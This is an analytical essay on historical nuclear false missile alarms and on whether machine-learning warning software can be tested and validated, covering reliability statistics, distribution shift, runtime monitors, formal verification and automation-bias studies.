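The first false message, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and showed SAC 2,020 missiles and the Pentagon's alternate command post 9,000. The only response was a technical investigation. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown gave Carter a timed account of the much longer alarm on 3 June.

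| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and a conference begins |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screen showed nothing unusual because its data arrived by another route, so when SAC telephoned, the NORAD crew could not see what their equipment was sending. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post still recognised the data as false within minutes. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers changed in a way that no attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

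The alarm lasted half an hour partly because the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to let everyone know there was no threat. Under the standing procedures, such a conference also prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

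Engineers then installed software to catch a repeat of the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the error came back and the new software missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again during the 17-minute alert. GAO lists the alert as a fifth threat assessment conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from that day, confirms the senators' view that it did not reach that level.

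NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, added automatic checks for corrupted data, and gave the NORAD crew a display of what they were sending out. SAC also changed the orders for its duty officer, who previously had to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) summarises the new rule, under which he would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

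Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again. The contractor's engineers still concluded that the chip was to blame, and the pattern of random twos supports that conclusion.

### Why NORAD's computers failed

The public explanations for these alarms were the chip and the test data, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) looked for earlier causes. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. The computers had so little capacity that NORAD postponed 49 of its missile warning requirements. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. By 1981 the system was five years late and consisted of 84 computers running more than 10 million instructions.

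GAO blamed these decisions for the delays, but it traced the false alarms to simpler faults. Engineers had tested software on the live system, and no program checked outgoing warnings against the data used to produce them. More powerful computers run the same way could have produced the same alarms.

Hart and Goldwater also thought that the government's rules for buying computers were hindering NORAD, and wanted missile warning exempted from them. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. It recommended letting NORAD choose computers that suited its work, but through ordinary competition.

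Fixing the chip and the test procedures did not end false reports. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that they were still happening and that the system still used incompatible computers. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that none of five modernisation programmes had produced a working phase after almost eight years of development.

### Sunlight on the clouds, 1983

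On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. By his account, the system reported a missile launch from an American base, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Within minutes, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. A surprise attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The last reason was weak in the first minutes, because missiles from the American interior would still have been below the radars' horizon. He also said the decision was partly a guess.

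The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the designers had not allowed for. The satellites watched the American missile fields from the side so that a rocket's plume would stand out against dark space, but at certain times this lined up the sun, the clouds and a satellite. Engineers reportedly corrected the software, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that watched the same fields from a different position.

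This is much less certain than what is known about NORAD. No Soviet log or investigation report has been published. The incident became public only in the 1990s, through the recollections of Petrov and General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the warning forces. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. If so, a minute-by-minute record may never have existed.

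Petrov could not launch anything, and several people above him would have had to believe the alarm before a launch, though retellings often present him as the one man who prevented a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have considered a nuclear launch on data from a single system. That is plausible, but governments have an interest in making their own safeguards sound reliable.

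The documents that exist concern the mood in Moscow. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, which shows that from 1981 the agency's main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Other papers in the collection show that some senior officials, to varying degrees, feared a Western attack in 1983 under cover of a NATO exercise. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. Petrov's superiors might have been more ready to believe a false warning than American officers were in 1979.

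### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian warning radar crews, who detected a real rocket climbing steeply from a region where American submarines might operate. Russian planners worried that an attack could begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind the radars before the main strike.

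The launch and the lost notice are well established. So is President Boris Yeltsin's statement to reporters the next day that he had, for the first time, used his "black briefcase", the portable terminal that connects the president with his commanders. This alarm is therefore the only one of the five known to have reached a national leader while it was still going on.

What happened in between is less clear. In popular accounts, Yeltsin spent a few minutes deciding whether to retaliate, until the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Sceptics suspect that he exaggerated, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to look in command. They also doubt that his advisers mistook one rocket for an attack when nothing suggested that the United States had launched anything else. Opening a briefcase also falls far short of preparing to fire. These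 doubts weaken Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk in calm times, which rests partly on this case.

Afterwards the governments revised how they passed on notices of research launches. Nothing had been wrong with the radar.

### What automation would have changed

| Alarm | Main cause | Could better automation have prevented it? | Would a more automated system have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
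| 1960 | Sensing, and software that did not allow for the moon | Yes, by rejecting the moon's echoes | Only if its designers had thought of the moon or required a predicted point of impact |
| November 1979 | Procedure: tests on a live system | Yes, by labelling simulated data and blocking it | Yes if it checked the sensors directly, no if it relied on the NORAD display |
| June 1980 | Hardware, and no software check on messages | Yes, by comparing each message with its source | Yes if it checked the sensors directly, no if it relied on NORAD's messages |
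| 1983 | Sensing, and software that misread sunlight | Probably, with a second viewing angle | Probably not, since the computer rated the alarm as reliable |
| 1995 | Procedure: a notice that did not arrive | Partly, by matching launches to notices automatically | Unclear, because the rocket was real |

Most of the preventive measures in the table would have needed only a few written rules, which engineers could have added in 1960 or 1980 without machine learning if they had known which fault to expect. The 1983 alarm is the best case for a learned detector, which might have distinguished sunlight changing slowly on a cloud from a rising plume. But the detector would have needed examples of such sunlight, and the designers had not realised it was a problem.

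Whether a more automated system would have stopped the alarms depends mainly on which data it used. On 3 June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct feeds from the satellites and radars could have rejected the warning in seconds. It would have done better than SAC's officers, who put crews into bombers in less than two minutes, as their orders required. But a program that relied only on NORAD's messages would have received a report of 2,020 missiles and had no other data to check it against.

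In 1960 and 1983, by contrast, people used knowledge that was not in the sensor data. Slemon knew where Khrushchev was, and Petrov had an idea of what a first strike would look like. Designers could write such knowledge into software, but the resulting rules would be unreliable. Petrov thought five missiles were too few to start a war, yet Russian officers in 1995 took a single missile seriously. A machine that always followed Petrov's reasoning would dismiss a small attack meant to kill the leadership or blind the radars.

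Human judgement prolonged one of the five alarms, when the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to close the matter. It did not start any of them, unless someone's slip put the test data on the screens in 1979. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" among the command posts after the data had been judged false, and asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

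### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machines' mistake. Brown (1980) went further in *False Missile Alerts* and was confident that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst, takes a similar view in Warrior Maven. He considers talk of near misses greatly exaggerated and points out that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

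In both NORAD alarms, officers came to doubt the warning within minutes by comparing it with data from other sensors, as the designers had intended. But the number of conferences is an imperfect measure of danger, since officers have some discretion over which kind to call. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and Brown during the Oregon radar alarm of October 1979. The staff considered doing so while a lower-level conference was under way.

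Sagan argues that the same faults could have ended worse in other circumstances, for example if tension had been higher or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The second possibility is plausible, because American sensors detected real launches during a Soviet exercise in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, officers trying to confirm the false numbers would have found some real missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* likewise attributes the scepticism in November 1979 partly to low tension.

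Some insiders were also uneasy about false alarms. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", in remarks the National Security Archive later published. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

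These judgements are compatible because they concern different questions. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the alarms of June 1980 nearly caused a war, and the records suggest that they did not. Sagan asks how often such alarms would cause a war if they kept happening, including during a crisis.

Five false alarms without a launch are weak evidence of how often a false alarm would cause one. If each alarm independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch, all five would end without one 95 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, this would happen 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Even with a 45 per cent chance, it would happen about one time in twenty.

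A larger sample is more reassuring. If all 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 count as trials, a 2 per cent chance of launch in each would have resulted in no launches only about one time in twenty. But most of these threats were much easier to dismiss than a screen full of missiles. They show that crews handle ordinary doubtful reports well, but they are weaker evidence of how crews would handle a convincing report during a confrontation.

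The record of past false alarms also has a survivorship bias that counting more cases can't remove. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, too few people and archives might have survived for historians to study it. Survivors would therefore find roughly the same record, with no such war in it, whether the danger had been small or large.

Harmless false alarms may be weaker evidence of safety if observers had to survive them to study them. Suppose someone initially thinks the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. After seeing five harmless alarms, an observer who was sure to survive either way should raise the probability of the 1 per cent figure from 50 to about 62 per cent. An observer who could exist only if all five were harmless would see the same record whichever figure was right, and on this reasoning should stay at 50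 per cent. Historians are somewhere in between, because a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors and records. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's own survival should count as evidence that the risk was low.

Records of how far each alarm travelled are more useful evidence, because survivors can see alarms that stopped at many different points. If the early safeguards were poor, several alarms should have reached a president, but only the 1995 rocket alarm is known to have done so. This suggests that the safeguards were strong, at least in calm times.

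How strongly the list supports that view depends on which alarms are missing from it. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD, were almost unknown for many years, and the alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for decades. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. Neither Russia nor China has published conference counts like those of Hart and Goldwater.

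## Can tests prove a warning system for an attack never seen?

The record of past false alarms is too limited to show how safe new warning software would be, so confidence in it has to come mainly from tests. But nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack. How good the software must be also depends on the base rate, or how often nuclear attacks happen.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises one serious false alarm a year. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones have the same effect. In 10,000 years the system would report about one real attack and 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

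share = a × d / (a × d + f)

where a is the chance of an attack in a given period, d is the detection rate and f is the expected number of false alarms in that period. Here the share is about 1 in 10,000. If engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one a century, it rises only to about 1 per cent. Perfect detection would hardly change it.

The result suggests that better software is unlikely to make alarms believable, but it depends on the base rate, which isn't constant. In a confrontation with a 1 per cent chance of attack within a month, the same two systems perform very differently.

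| Period | Chance of attack | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1 in 10,000 | One a year | 0.01% |
| Ordinary year | 1 in 10,000 | One a century | 1% |
| Month of crisis | 1 in 100 | One a year | 11% |
| Month of crisis | 1 in 100 | One a century | 92% |

In peacetime an officer who assumes that every alarm is false will almost always be right, whichever system is running. In a crisis, the false-alarm rate and an accurate estimate of it matter much more. If tests show one false alarm a century but the true rate during a crisis is one a decade, a commander who puts the chance that an alarm is real at 92 per cent should put it at 54 per cent. The true rate is also most likely to differ from the tested one during a crisis, because both sides are moving forces, holding exercises and perhaps jamming each other's sensors.

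### Three hundred quiet years

Testers can use a formula called the rule of three to work out how many trials they need to show that failures are rare. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time. For small p, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

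A year without a false alarm shows only that the system raises fewer than three a year. Showing that it raises fewer than one a century takes about 300 years without a false alarm. Showing that it detects 99.9 per cent of attacks takes about 3,000 representative attacks without a miss, or about 4,700 if it misses one.

Operating experience is far too limited to prove that a warning system is reliable. Even if the American infrared satellites had never contributed to a serious false alarm since 1970, those 56 years would show only that such alarms happen less than about once every 19 years. Engineers have also replaced both the satellites and the software in that time.

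The figure of 3,000 attacks needs some interpretation because an attack usually involves many missiles. If a detector missed one missile in ten and its misses were unrelated, it would almost never miss all of a salvo of twenty, so even a mediocre detector could be very good at noticing a large attack. But misses may well be related. If the attacker uses an unfamiliar rocket motor, the software may misread every missile for the same reason, and the tester then learns little more from twenty missiles than from one.

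### What two papers showed in 1993

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors faced this problem long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years to see one failure on a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

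Early warning doesn't need anything so strict. One false alarm a century is roughly one in 877,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. But warning software is harder to test in bulk than flight software. Each of ten thousand aircraft adds new evidence because it flies through different weather, whereas ten thousand copies of a warning program would all receive the same sensor data and make the same mistake.

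Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports test data from a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times the expected wait, so each gain in reliability was taking more testing than the last. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

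Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies if an observer knows nothing else about the system. After t years without a failure, the chance of a further s years without one is t/(t + s). After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is 50 per cent, and the chance of another hundred is about 9 per cent. An observer needs strong evidence from another source to justify more confidence.

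Redundancy is another possible way around the problem, but how much it helps depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system accepts any answer that at least two versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Two learned detectors that share training data would probably share blind spots too.

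Testing may not reveal that software versions fail together more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions failed independently would think the system was about 300 times safer than it was.

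### What has been answered since

Butler and Finelli allowed for one exception. A system is far easier to test if it rarely receives an input and testers can run it much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second for each test, even the one-in-a-billion standard would take only 1.3 years. The exception matters for early warning because assessing an attack is a rare job, although watching the sky for false alarms is continuous. A computer could work through 3,000 simulated attacks in days.

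Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

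They still considered their basic message valid, because even when simulation makes it easy to run many trials, a tester has to trust the simulator that produces the inputs and the "oracle", the means of deciding what the right answer was. Both are hard to get right in early warning. Nobody can check whether a simulated attack resembles a real one, and this, rather than the number of trials, is now the main obstacle to testing for missed attacks.

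### Stand-ins for an attack

Testers have several substitutes for a nuclear attack, but each differs from a real one in some way. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use.

**Missile tests** provide the most realistic data on the weapons themselves. When Russia or China tests a long-range missile, American satellites record the plume of a type they would have to recognise in a war. These launches can show whether software detects a missile, identifies its type and predicts where it will land. But they usually involve only one or a few missiles, launched from familiar places, with nobody jamming the sensors. Either country could also hide a modified motor or a new decoy until a war, and successful detections in earlier tests would not show whether the software could handle it.

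**Space launches** happen several times a week, so they are useful for checking sensors and for testing whether software raises false alarms over harmless rockets. But they usually come from known sites, often with notice. A model trained on them could learn to treat any rocket from those sites as harmless instead of judging its trajectory. It would score well on similar launches, but it could raise a false alarm over a research rocket launched from an unexpected island, as in Norway in 1995, or miss a missile launched from near a spaceport.

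Recent wars have exposed warning systems to real missile attacks amid fires, explosions and aircraft, which tests can't do. Anita McCorvey, who leads the team that maintains the American warning satellites' systems, said her staff work beside the operators during events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and immediately see what causes the operators trouble (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, published by the Space Force). This experience is good evidence about heavy workloads and short-range missiles. It is weaker evidence about hundreds of intercontinental missiles launched at once, since these burn for longer and would come from other places.

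**Replayed sensor records** let developers run years of stored data through a new program in days and compare the results with the old program's. They are probably the best test for ordinary false alarms, because they contain real sunlight and gas flares. But thousands of false tracks may come from the same few weather patterns, in which case they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent trials would. The people and software that labeled the records may also have made mistakes. If they missed a faint launch ten years ago, the archive lists it as harmless, and a new model that discards it is scored as correct.

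**Simulated data** is the only data developers can get on a massed attack. They can vary the weather, the number of missiles and which sensors have already failed, and they will find many faults. But the simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and a model trained on it can learn the simulator's quirks.

An experiment with radar images suggests how much accuracy is lost by training on simulations. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers trained a classifier entirely on simulated images of military vehicles, then tested it on real ones. It was right about 75 per cent of the time. A network in *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) scored 99.5 per cent on ten classes of military vehicle. The tests differed in detail, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss, and simulators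 may have improved since. Two techniques, varying the simulated scenes at random and training on deliberately distorted images, together added about 45 points to the 2022 classifier's score. The researchers could confirm that these techniques worked by testing on real images, but developers of early warning systems have no real images of a nuclear attack to test on.

### An enemy who chooses the input

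All the statistics so far assume that difficult inputs turn up by chance, whereas an enemy looks for them. A detector that fails on one input in a million is excellent when only the weather produces difficult inputs, but it offers little protection if an opponent can find and reproduce the input that makes it fail.

Researchers have fooled infrared detectors. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) reviews attacks in which patterns of heat-emitting bulbs, specially designed clothing and simple patches made detectors fail, including ones for pedestrians and vehicles. Hiding a rocket plume from a satellite would be much harder, because the attacker would have to alter a huge heat source without impairing the rocket. Decoys that imitate warheads are more practical, and states already use them.

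Testers can hire people to attack the software before an enemy does. Hruby and Miller want rigorous tests against poisoned data and false signals before any deployment, and continuous checks afterward. But in 2021 they judged that methods for testing AI systems were at a very early stage. Even if the hired attackers fail, a better-funded opponent who has studied the system for years may still succeed.

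### What machine learning has achieved so far

The most relevant public result comes from the American warning system. According to Sodders, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. McCorvey's team proposed a machine-learning filter that examines dozens of features of each track, which Northrop Grumman later developed. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives a lower figure of 70 per cent.

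Either figure would be a large improvement. At 80 per cent, an operator would face about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. The trial included so many tracks that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The claim that the filter lost no real event is much less informative, because the Space Force did not say how many real events the trial included. If the tracks had the usual mix, about 83 were real. By the rule of three, losing none of 83 shows only that the filter loses fewer than about one real event in 28. The team may have deliberately included many more real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

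An operator has a chance to catch a missile that the filter has wrongly labelled a false alarm, but not one that it has removed from the display. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which could mean removing some tracks. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show operators any object it rated unlikely to be a missile and let them decide. Stengel added that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared, so for a time the filter would not be trained on each new type.

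Machine learning may already have a wider role. The Space Force's Space Operations Command announced that a space warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for the infrared satellites on 23 September 2025. An executive at SciTec, the contractor, said in SpaceWar that the software, part of a programme called FORGE, uses "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive to faint threats. His description is promotional and includes no error rates, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that machine learning remains outside missile warning. Stengel observed that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

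Academic researchers publish much more detail, though they use data that is easier to obtain. They test detectors on public infrared images in which the target covers only a few pixels. *Point Source Target Detection and Localization in Single Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023) describes missile warning as a similar problem because threats often appear in satellite images as dim points among clutter. Real satellite images of the right kind are scarce, which *Synthesis of a Multispectral Image Dataset for ML-Based Space Surveillance* (Kildare, Knight and colleagues, 2025) names as a limit on training models to detect objects re-entering the atmosphere.

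Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, measured the effect of distribution shift on detection. They trained 16 existing networks on two of three public image collections and tested them on the third, repeating this until they had tested on each collection. The networks found 93 to 97 per cent of the targets in the easiest collection but 72 to 82 per cent in the hardest. A network the researchers designed for unfamiliar data did better, finding 83 to 99 per cent across the three collections and raising, on average, less than half as many false alarms as the networks it was built on.

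Results can also depend on which collection of data is used for training and which for testing. A detector in *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) scored 69 out of 100 on a combined measure of misses and false detections when its developers trained it on one collection and tested it on another. When they swapped the two, it scored 86. So a good result on one unfamiliar collection doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, a 2026 survey by Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, concludes that performance falls on unseen scenes even after training on large collections.

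These percentages show that a score on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. They don't predict how well a warning satellite would do, because a missile plume is often brighter than the targets in these images and a satellite can follow it through many frames.

The same experiments also weaken the case for keeping written rules. Fu and colleagues ran six older, hand-designed methods on the same images. Distribution shift hardly affects these methods because they do not depend on training data, but they found only 59 to 91 per cent of the targets and usually raised more false alarms. These results suggest that a learned detector is often still better in unfamiliar conditions than the rules it would replace.

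### Running the new system in silence

Advocates of automation have good answers to some of these problems. The most practical is to run the new software on live data alongside the old system and record its outputs without letting anyone act on them. According to SpaceWar, the Space Force did something similar with an earlier part of FORGE, testing it on real events alongside the existing systems before delivery.

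Silent running removes any doubt that the ordinary inputs are realistic. It works very well for frequent errors, because engineers could confirm within a few weeks whether false tracks had fallen by 80 per cent. It also gives them a list of cases in which the old and new systems produced different results, and they can investigate each one.

The rule of three still applies to rare errors. Ten years without a serious false alarm would show a rate below about one every three years. The Space Force's figures imply about five real events a month, which seems low and may mean that it counts a whole salvo as one event. At that rate, a year of silent running would include about 60 real events. If the software missed none of them, that would show that it misses fewer than one in 20. Showing that it detects 99.9 per cent would take 50 years without a miss. The trial would not show how the software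 behaves in a crisis unless one happened during it.

### Giving machine learning a narrow job

Developers can also confine machine learning to a small step and leave the rest to software that people can read. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a civil system that does this to find gas leaks from space. A learned model marks possible plumes in images from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. A separate program then scores each candidate against a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone and, in two years of data, found 157 methane releases that earlier work had missed.

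A warning system could use a model to flag possible launches and the laws of rocket flight to reject impossible ones. This physical check would help considerably with false alarms from sunlight and clouds, because a glint cannot accelerate like a rocket for long. It would help much less with a harmless rocket, which obeys the same laws as a missile. It also could not recover a launch that the model never flagged.

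A narrow task such as filtering out false tracks is easier to test, because the software's answer for each track is either right or wrong. An estimate of the probability that a war has begun can't be checked this way. Tests therefore provide much stronger grounds for validating a false-track filter than for validating software that assesses an attack, even if both use the same kind of neural network.

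### Monitors and proofs

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the model while it works. It may flag inputs that look too different from the training data, or check whether the model's confidence makes sense given the state of the sensors. Monitors can catch a broken sensor or an unfamiliar source of heat, and developers can test them on data they deliberately left out of training.

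A nuclear attack would itself look unlike anything in the training data, so a monitor that suppressed unfamiliar inputs could suppress the attack. It is safer for the monitor to pass these inputs to rule-based software and to the crew, with a clear label that the model may be unreliable on them. The label would alert the crew to some errors that would otherwise stay hidden, but it would also leave them unsure of the model's output when they may be under attack.

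Formal verification offers stronger assurance than testing. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many simple switches, so a program can sometimes calculate every output that a whole range of inputs could produce. An engineer might ask whether the filter could ever discard a track that climbs above a certain height, faster than a certain speed. The program either finds such a track or proves that none exists. In a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Fishberg of MIT argues that nuclear command needs this kind of worst-case assurance because good average performance is not enough. He writes that such assurance is becoming possible for certain classes of AI problem.

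The main limit is the size of the network. Each switch can be on or off, so 50 of them allow about a million billion combinations. Some methods rule out most of these in groups, but large networks remain very hard to verify. A filter that takes in a few dozen numbers per track is a plausible candidate for verification. For a large network that processes whole images, engineers usually prove something weaker, such as that slight changes to one particular image won't alter the output.

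As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, a proof also applies only to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. If glare makes the satellite misjudge an object's height, the filter can behave exactly as proved and still be wrong. But for a small filter, verification could nearly eliminate the missed attacks in which the sensors measure a missile correctly and the software discards it.

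### Adding the evidence together

No engineer would rely on one of these methods alone. A developer can combine replayed records, a silent trial, proofs about small parts and a good history with similar products, and argue that the combination justifies more confidence than any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini agreed, but calculated that the gain is usually modest. If a company's method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent, which is reassuring for most purposes but leaves a one in ten chance that the new system falls short.

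A more promising idea appears in their 2011 paper. Careful development and proof don't show that a program fails once in so many years. They are evidence that it may contain no relevant fault at all. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied this to pairs of programs, one complicated and one simple enough to be possibly perfect. If the system acts only when both agree, then

rate of wrong action ≤ (failure rate of the complicated program) × (chance that the simple program is imperfect)

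Suppose a learned detector would raise one serious false alarm every ten years, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that a short rule-based check has no fault that would let such an alarm through. The expected rate of serious false alarms that pass the check is then at most one in 1,000 years. Neither number takes centuries of testing to establish, so for false alarms this method narrows the gap more than any other.

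This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, the 99 per cent is a judgement about both the check and the rule written into it, and a perfect program with the wrong rule would still pass a harmless rocket as a missile. Second, a check that can block a false alarm can also block a real one. Designers could instead sound the alarm when either program detects an attack, but this protects against misses by letting through the false alarms of both, so the "always/never" conflict remains.

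The rule-based system in service today was never statistically proven either, so it would be unfair to demand such proof only from its replacement. Littlewood and Strigini describe three honest options when a system's safety can't be proved: officials can leave it unused, use it while admitting limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk. In their 1993 paper, they noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because preventing faults competes with defending against the enemy.

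Horowitz's cautious military could therefore recognise and reject software that does its daily work badly, such as a filter that lets through too many clouds or misses one launch in ten. But it could not rely on tests to expose a fault that appears only in a massed attack or a crisis, so it might follow every rule and still approve software with such a fault.

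## Do operators and second sensors catch a machine's errors?

If tests miss a fault in warning software, the crew can still doubt a false report, and data from a different kind of sensor can still show that it is wrong. Both safeguards worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers compared NORAD's false warnings with data directly from the satellites and radars. But those officers handled doubtful reports every day, and a crew may be slower to question software that is nearly always right.

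Such excessive trust, called automation bias, could lead a crew to accept a false alarm as real. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. It could lead a crew to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they saw only part of each aircraft, for 10 or 7 seconds.

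After answering, participants in most rounds received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was about 20 per cent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew some, and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice. Describing the algorithm as well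 tested added less than 2 points.

These rates measure automation bias only loosely, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The participants also needed the help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds and guessing would have averaged 2.5. A trained officer has more knowledge to weigh against the machine's advice.

### The same test at West Point

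In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To separate mistakes from sensible changes of mind, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

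| | Cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which they switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with AI advice counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

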